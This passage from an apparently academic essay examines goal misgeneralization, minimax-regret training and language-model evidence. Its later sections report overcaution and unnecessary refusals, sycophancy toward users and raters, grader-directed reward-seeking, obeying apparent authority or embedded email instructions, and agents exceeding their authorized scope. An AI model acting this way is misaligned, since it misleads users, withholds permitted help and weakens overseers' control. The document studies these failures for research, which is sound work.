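The second theorem is less relevant to the question because its agent receives the goal as an input and observes the whole state of its environment, whereas an agent that infers intent must work out a goal it cannot observe. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in a partly hidden environment would have to learn about the hidden variables. They also show that an agent needs less knowledge to achieve every goal in one environment than to cope with changes to that environment. If two variables always change together, an agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one causes the other. Similarly, an office agent could learn to carry out every kind of request without learning whether principals' wishes explain their walks.

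Someone who has to approve an agent based on its behaviour faces the same gap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate what an observer can conclude about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. In their example, an AI that chooses between two treatments has learned their exact effects on ordinary patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The observer can conclude only that the AI rates the second treatment between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the AI could choose either.

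That calculation assumes the AI pursues the measure of health that the observer sees. If it instead pursues a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time when the real measure does, the range widens to between 0.64 worse and 0.82 better. If nothing links the proxy to the real measure, the range covers the whole scale. Watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range, so variety does help. But if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, no amount of data from the old environment rules out any choice.

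### One unreliable partner in a hundred

The theorems require low regret in every situation, but ordinary training maximizes an average, which rare failures barely lower.

Suppose an agent that always follows its partner scores +10 with a reliable partner and −10 with an unreliable one. Another agent checks its partner against its own experience and scores +10 and +4 respectively. If 1% of partners are unreliable, the follower averages $0.99\times 10-0.01\times 10=9.80$ and the checker averages $0.99\times 10+0.01\times 4=9.94$, so training should favour the checker by 0.14 points. But if checking lowers its score by 0.2 points per episode, perhaps because the agent pauses or sometimes suspects a good partner, the checker averages 9.74 and training favours the follower.

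| Share of unreliable partners | Always follows | Checks at no cost | Checks at a cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.79 |
| 1% | 9.80 | 9.94 | 9.74 |
| 2% | 9.60 | 9.88 | 9.68 |
| 10% | 8.00 | 9.40 | 9.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 7.00 | 6.80 |

The checker gains 14 points in each episode with an unreliable partner, so checking raises average reward only if such episodes make up more than $0.2/14$, or about 1.4%, of training. At a share of 1%, training contains distinguishing cases, and the proxy fails in every one. The reply's premise still does not hold, because the proxy loses an average of only 0.14 points per episode from these failures, less than the 0.2 points it gains by not checking.

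Including more unreliable partners in training solves this but creates another problem, because the agent also learns from training how common such partners are. In the earlier calculation for GoalCycle3D, an unreliable partner led its follower into a penalty on 90% of visits and a reliable one on 2%. If half of the training partners were unreliable, an agent that had learned these rates would be 98% sure after one penalty that its partner was unreliable, and would leave. If only one partner in a hundred is unreliable in deployment, 69% of the partners it leaves at that point will be reliable ones that it should have kept following. The designer could reduce the share of unreliable partners again late in training, but once it fell below 1.4%, training would begin to favour the follower.

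### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent to minimize the largest regret an adversary could cause by choosing the levels, rather than maximize its average score. This objective is called minimax regret. In the example above, regret is how much less an agent earns than one that knew from the start which kind of partner it had, and so earned 10 with a reliable partner or 4 with an unreliable one without checking. The follower's regret is 0 with a reliable partner and 14 with an unreliable one, while the checker's is 0.2 with either. The checker's largest regret is therefore smaller, however rare unreliable partners are.

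They prove two theorems. The first, described earlier, is that training for a high average score can allow a policy that pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. That policy's loss grows with the share of such levels in use. The second is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of the same levels. An agent that can see which level it is on could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero loses at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them.

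The experiments used three mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly what share was needed before the agent pursued the true goal under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution.

| Maze | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
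| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third maze, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to keep collecting keys after all the chests are open. In CoinRun, by comparison, varying 2% of the training levels was enough, so a designer cannot assume that the share that works in one task will work in another.

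The minimax methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train it on those. One method only replays levels it has already drawn, while another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. When 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, all of these methods solved the first maze. When ACCEL could calculate the exact regret on each level, it was very robust in all three mazes, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

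That exact calculation requires a program that solves each maze, which is rarely available for real tasks. Without one, the method estimates regret by comparing the agent's current score with its highest score so far on the level. In the keys and chests maze, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. A mouse seldom gets a high score by luck on a level with only three chests, so the method underestimated regret there. The simpler replay method fails when distinguishing levels are so rare that it hardly ever draws one.

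For an agent that infers goals, the adversary would have to choose principals as well as levels, and the guarantee becomes weaker. The agent cannot see what its principal wants, so no agent can act perfectly for every principal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only a modified bound for such cases, which allows for the regret that no agent could avoid.

That unavoidable regret can be large if the adversary may choose any principal at all. Suppose a principal walks to one of two rooms. An ordinary principal wants that room, and a contrary one wants the other. Following her has a regret of 1 if she is contrary, and going to the other room has a regret of 1 if she is ordinary. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of one half in either case, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible. The minimax agent would therefore ignore its principal. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict the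 adversary to principals who behave somewhat like people, which brings back the assumptions about people that no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

A designer who could predict the likely proxy would know which cases to add to distinguish it from the intended goal. Brown and Young built a method for predicting their maze agents' preferences among coloured shapes from each agent's training history. They added 190 agents trained with distracting objects in some of their mazes, for a total of 298, and tested each on the same 276 pairs of objects.

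Their method replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape, and the agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value. A table shared by all the agents specifies how strongly training affects each feature. To predict an agent's preferences, the method simulates how training changes the ten numbers.

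In a simplified version with invented figures, shape is twice as salient as colour, so every shape has strength 2 and every colour has strength 1. Training an agent to seek a red cross raises that object's value to 1. Each feature's share of this value is proportional to the square of its strength, so the cross shape contributes 0.8 and the colour red 0.2. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross, worth 0.8, to a red ring, worth 0.2.

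Next, the agent trains on red rings. Their value must rise from 0.2 to 1, and the 0.8 increase is split in the same proportions, with 0.64 going to the ring shape and 0.16 to red. A red ring is now worth 1, but a red cross is worth 1.16. The agent has learned its second goal, but it would still choose a red cross over a red ring. If it had trained on red rings first, it would prefer the ring.

Among the agents that trained on a single goal, the cross was the most salient feature and black the least. In the fitted table, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. When they fitted it to agents trained without distractors, it also worked for agents trained with distractors. A version based only on the last stage of training did worse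 than the full method, but a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than the worked example might suggest.

In this small world, a designer can predict that an agent trained on red crosses will follow the shape. If the colour is what matters, the designer should add levels in which a red ring and a blue cross appear together. Listing the levels needed this way is much shorter than listing every combination of objects. But all the agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, each combination of stages was trained only once, and Brown and Young already knew the ten features because they had drawn the objects. Nobody has a comparable list for inference rules. Making one would mean training a few hundred agents on different groups of principals, then testing which cue each agent follows when, for example, the principal's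 words indicate one room but she walks towards another.

### Variety that nobody thought of

The general objection to the reply is that designers cannot list every kind of variety that will matter. Shah and colleagues' assistant kept recommending restaurants to Alice during a pandemic, and training it with more restaurants, more friends or a wider range of budgets would not have helped. Bellot and colleagues' result for unspecified changes gives this objection a formal basis. A guarantee based on variety covers only the kinds of variety that somebody specified.

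Still, designers do not have to think of each case themselves. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues started ACCEL with no distinguishing levels. It still prevented goal misgeneralization if its random edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner, and nobody had to tell it what the proxy was. If the edits could not create such levels, the agent never trained on any. The designer therefore needs a generator that can produce the important cases, which is easier than listing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also expect that more capable systems will make better adversaries, able to find or construct rare cases that people would miss.

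This moves the difficulty into the generator. The cheese could move because someone had programmed it as an object with a position. A generator of social calendars would similarly need to represent a disease that makes meeting indoors dangerous before an adversary could use one. The method also needs a reliable reward in every case it finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. For an agent that serves people, the unusual cases are often ones where a principal has not yet worked out what she wants. Early in a pandemic, Alice might not know whether she would rather meet in a park or make a video call.

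How much the gaps matter depends on how the agent will be used. An office agent that only meets the staff of one building needs training principals like them, and a few hundred recorded deliveries might contain nearly every habit that matters. The objection is much stronger for an agent that anyone may use for any purpose, because some of its principals will differ from the training principals in ways nobody recorded.

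### Asking for help

If some proxies will always survive training, the agent could at least recognize when it is unsure and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, again using CoinRun and an agent that encountered the coin in new places only after training. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in such places, and it chose the first agent's next move whenever asked for help. They tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin with how often it asked for help.

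In the first experiment, the agent asked when it was uncertain which move to make. All five measures of uncertainty did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

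A program that detects unusual observations worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw picture. However, asking the mentor for help at random moments worked about as well as using this program to decide when to ask, and clearly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random requests sometimes came early in the level, when the mentor could still lead the agent to the coin.

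To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which a real designer could not do. Both did far better than any other method. One saw the picture and asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the first agent's internal state and asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all. Its training had never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

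An agent cannot be unsure about something it has learned to ignore. MEDAL-ADR probably had this weakness too. Penalties gave it little reason to doubt its partner, so it might never have asked for help, even with a rule to ask when in doubt. Training it with unreliable partners would create that doubt, but asking for help was supposed to replace this kind of variety in training.

Random requests avoid this problem because they do not depend on the agent's doubts, but they are slow. An agent that asked before 5% of its visits to spheres would on average make its first request at the twentieth visit, and by then it could have lost nearly 20 points because of an anti-expert. An ideal reader that expected one partner in a hundred to be unreliable would have left after two penalties. More frequent requests would limit the damage but take up more of someone's time. There was also nobody to ask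 in GoalCycle3D. The office agent's principal is nearby, so it can ask her whether she wants a parcel in the kitchen before leaving it there.

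## What language models trained with many users show

Language models have learned from a far wider range of people than the agents described so far have. Developers first train a model to predict text by a vast number of writers. In *post-training*, they adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If enough variety forced a learner to infer intent, these models should infer it well.

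Language models trained with many users are an imperfect test, because predicting someone's text does not require a model to serve that person. In GoalCycle3D the goal is known, but in post-training only the user knows what they want, so ratings by people or other models have to stand in for the reward $R_g$. When a language model misreads a user, it may have learned a proxy inference rule from correct ratings, the ratings may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the model may be unable to do better.

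### Examples that fit more than one rule

Shah and colleagues describe an early case, in which the language model Gopher asked "What's 6?" when nothing was unknown. Lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake, because Gopher correctly answered that 6 + 2 is 8 when the user replied "6". A bad reward doesn't explain it either, because Gopher had only learned to predict text. Every example in its prompt contained questions, so another was likely to follow. Gopher arguably did what its training called for, like the agent that followed an anti-expert.

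Post-trained models make similar mistakes. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes models that correctly infer what a user means but still ask "is this what you mean?", and models that question details the user has already given.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest modern counterpart to the Gopher test. Each of the paper's 3,500 prompts gives several worked examples that follow a false rule, such as one from a pseudoscientific theory, and then asks a question about the real world. The wording hints that the rule is only somebody's personal theory or an unsupported revision. For instance, a prompt might show several falling times calculated as if heavy objects fell faster, then ask how long a real object takes to fall. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer and how often it gave the answer that follows from the false rule.

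| Model | True answer | False rule's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% |

Some of these prompts may be unclear, because a user who sets out a theory and then asks a question may want the answer the theory gives. But not knowing what the user wants explains only part of the result. The examples in the prompts misled Qwen3 models more than the user's stated belief did. Removing the examples increased how often the models chose the true answer over the false one by an average of 29.83 percentage points, while removing only the statement of the theory increased it by 7.53 points.

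Larger models were better at finding the rule in the examples but no better at judging whether it applied. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models tested, accuracy on ordinary tasks with examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the rate of choosing the true answer over the false one fell slightly, from 27.58% to 24.12%.

Meta-training lowered accuracy on the true answers by up to 14.95 points compared with the untuned model. The methods were MetaICL, which trains a model on many tasks, each presented through examples, and Symbol Tuning, which also replaces the labels in the examples with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to read them, much as shuffling labels does. The examples in training were always a good guide to the answer, as the expert always was for MEDAL-ADR, so the models never had to learn when to disregard them.

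The researchers add the missing cases by training on matched pairs of prompts that ask the same question, where the demonstrated rule applies in one prompt but not the other. Across four models, this improved ordinary learning from examples by an average of 5.84 points and accuracy on the true answers by 9.20 points over the untuned models. The matched pairs therefore helped without teaching the models to ignore examples altogether. But the reasons a rule did not apply, such as being private or hypothetical, were much the same in training and testing, so the gain may not extend to other reasons for distrusting an example.

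More examples help only if they distinguish between the possible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that point to one, using the same test questions for both. The examples that point to one rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples increased.

### Cues that nobody meant to teach

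A model can also learn a misleading cue in training and respond to it with every later user. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that "The correct answer is 5+8=13." The reply gave the correct sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

They traced a similar fault to its source in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published its training data. About 250 training examples were questions about when someone invented a thing they had not invented, and the correct response to each rejected the premise. After training on them, Tülu 3 also rejected true premises phrased the same way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not.

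This is strong evidence of a proxy inference rule. The model learned to respond to the form of a question instead of whether its premise was true, even though every training answer was correct. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model without those examples, or with added examples of true inventions, it made the mistake less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

A correct reward does not always remove such a habit. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers used software that Tülu 3 could not run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 relied on that software 50% more often, inventing its output, and became less accurate. The habit persisted after later reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

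Murray and colleagues also searched for misplaced behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found examples in all of them, including needless code and refusals of harmless requests. The search was designed to find failures, so it does not measure how common they are in ordinary use. Prompts that produced failures generally still did so tens of percent of the time after rephrasing, so the failures did not depend on exact wording. The researchers could not trace the failures to training data, which the companies have not published. Instructions in the context could suppress some of the behaviours, so at least part of the problem can be corrected without retraining.

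### The purpose behind a request

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven open-weight models on several versions of this question, and six favoured walking in every version.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood the purpose would recommend driving at every distance. But each model's preference for walking fell with distance, much as it did when the user only wanted a coffee. The purpose shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too little to make six of the models choose driving at short distances. The seventh chose driving because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

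A correct answer to the car question can therefore come from a general preference for driving. To distinguish this preference from an inference about the unstated purpose, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right choice. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters agreed on the right choice in each version. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when the unstated purpose required it and when it did not.

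| Model | When required | When not required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

The best models scored close to the human raters or slightly above them, so these results do not support a general claim that language models respond only to the wording of a request. The human score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios. But all ten models they tested chose the demanding option unnecessarily more often than they missed a real need for it. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real need, which would have put it first on a test that measured only that, but it ranked fourth when the scenarios where the demanding option was unnecessary also counted.

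Scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the purpose required the object to be there, models chose correctly in 73% of these scenarios, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47%.

The cause varies between models. Stating the requirement, for example by adding that the couch is too heavy to carry, helped the weaker models most. It raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.16 more than adding an irrelevant detail did. These models could use the requirement when it was given but often failed to supply it themselves, so their failures partly reflect a lack of ability. Unnecessary caution looks more like the result of a proxy inference rule, such as "choose the safer option", though nobody has traced it to the models' training.

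A faulty reward could produce the same habit. The researchers told GPT-5.4 the requirement from the original version of each scenario, then had it grade answers. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. A developer who trained with such a grader would reward caution where it was not needed.

### When to ask

Sometimes a model cannot tell from a request what the user wants. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one possible meaning, from underspecified ones, whose meaning is clear but which lack facts the model needs. In either case, asking may work better than guessing.

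Current models usually guess when a question is incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed what each factual question referred to and gave the incomplete questions to five models. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time, and the share of questions that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents doing long research tasks most often answered an underspecified query without noting that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead.

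Asking the user can recover much of the performance that agents lose when a task is missing details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The agents then tried each task with and without a simulated user who could supply those details. The table gives the percentage of tasks in one set that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

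| Agent | One detail missing | Same, able to ask | Two details missing | Same, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

With the full instructions, these agents completed between 87% and 100% of the tasks. Pu and colleagues deliberately omitted many details whose absence caused failure, so completion fell more than it would have with ordinary omissions. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. A vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder to handle than a missing detail, because it led agents to guess confidently instead of noticing that information was missing.

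These agents evidently could ask useful questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) likewise finds that models can detect ambiguity to some extent but rarely ask about it, and ask even less when given retrieved documents. The paper suggests that training fails to reward admitting uncertainty. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a question. A model that would guess right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by asking, so it should always guess. If the user could reply, the reply let the model answer correctly, and the grader deducted only 0.1 for the question, asking would score 0.9, so the model should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.9. Under the first grader, training with a wide range of users would only give the model more practice at guessing.

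Models are still not good at inferring goals when the user has false beliefs. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested models on planning puzzles in which the user was mistaken about the starting situation. The models were given the user's plan and only some of the user's goals, and had to name all the goals. In puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, identified 88% of the goals but got the whole list right in only 52% of cases. In puzzles about satellites, the figures were 74% and 12%. Prompting models to ask questions greatly improved their results in some types of puzzle. No model asked questions without such a prompt, but this is weak evidence about whether they usually would, because the instructions told them to name the goals.

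### Fitting the approval of raters

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Developers often train a second model to predict such preferences, then reward the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that this sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering.

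The evidence here suggests that the reward is at least partly at fault. An agent that seeks its principal's approval is pursuing a proxy for what the principal wants, but unlike the CoinRun agent, it may be doing exactly what its reward favoured.

The distinction matters because variety cannot fix a reward that is wrong on the distinguishing cases. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and a rater compares an answer that corrects it with one that agrees. If the rater can check the facts, they choose the correction. If not, they choose the agreeable answer 90% of the time. When raters can check a share $c$ of such questions, the correction wins with probability

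$$c+0.1(1-c),$$

which exceeds one half only if $c$ is above about 44%. If raters can check just 30% of the questions, the correction wins 37% of the time, and adding more mistaken users to the training would teach the model to agree more reliably. The most rewarding policy would be to correct users where raters can check and to flatter them elsewhere. In that case a test made up of easily checked questions would miss the problem.

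Better ratings should help, but training against sycophancy can create a new proxy. Tülu 3's data included about 11,000 prompts that taught it to push back on users, including the examples about false inventions. Murray and colleagues found that removing this whole dataset made the model less likely to contradict users in general, including users who were right. Like a model that always agrees, a model that disagrees indiscriminately has not learned to infer what users need.

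*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether a model acts for the user or for whoever grades it. The researchers trained a model to put the user first, then compared how much the user and the grader influenced its coding style, such as whether it used double or single quotation marks. In three evaluations, the grader still had disproportionate influence. In preliminary experiments, this influence shrank when the researchers trained the model for longer and on more varied data, which gives some support to the variety reply. But part of the influence seems to have come from ideas about whose instructions take priority that the model did not learn from this training.

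### Whose instructions count

A language model often reads text from several sources. The developer of an application writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user adds requests. The model may also read web pages, files or the output of other programs. Some of that text may contain instructions, and a model that followed all of them would be obeying anyone whose text it read.

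Developers therefore train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives one version, which puts the platform's rules first, followed by the developer's instructions, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. If two instructions are compatible, the model should follow both.

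Models do not reliably rank sources in this way by default. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that on IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, performance drops sharply when instructions conflict, and stating the ranking in the prompt helps little. The drop suggests that models mainly have trouble choosing between instructions, not carrying them out. Another 2025 study found that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. A model that obeys whoever sounds important is using apparent authority as a proxy for whom to serve.

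A faulty reward could also contribute here. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), models acting as judges often preferred answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples drawn from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such judges to reward a model would be training it to put the user above the system prompt, even if the written policy said the opposite. The benchmark does not show that developers have done this.

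Training on conflicts between instructions rewards a model for learning how they are ranked. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), another model rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the model in training is rewarded for working out which instruction prevails. Half the training cases therefore distinguish a model that follows the ranking from one that doesn't, a far larger share than those at which a model might fail to learn from rare conflicts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* concludes from earlier work that models are unlikely to follow a ranking robustly without extra training. Training on the matched pairs in *When Context Misleads* taught models when a rule in the context had authority over the answer, which is related evidence that such training can work.

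A ranking of sources settles conflicts between instructions, but the model still has to infer what its principal wants. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email that contains a request to book a room. The assistant should report the request without booking the room. If the user instead says "deal with this email", booking the room may be what they want, even though the request comes from the lowest-ranked source. A model that had learned to ignore every request in an email would get the first case right and the second wrong. To handle both, it has to infer how much authority the user meant to give the email.

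### Staying within authorized scope

In 2026, developers also reported models that did not reliably stay within their authorized scope. An agent exceeds its scope when it takes actions or uses resources that the people in charge did not permit, even to complete the task they set.

The reports do not establish which of the three explanations accounts for such behaviour. An agent may have learned to treat any step that helps complete a task as permitted, which would be a proxy inference rule. Its training may have scored the result without penalizing what it did along the way, which would be a faulty reward. Or it may have failed to recognize the limit, or lost track of it during a long task.

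An evaluator could narrow this down by giving an agent two versions of a task in which the same action is useful but only one version permits it. If the agent acts the same way in both, its behaviour does not depend on the permission. If it can also state the limit correctly when asked, it is less likely to have simply misunderstood. Outsiders can run these tests on any model they have access to, but checking whether training rewarded the behaviour requires the developer's records.
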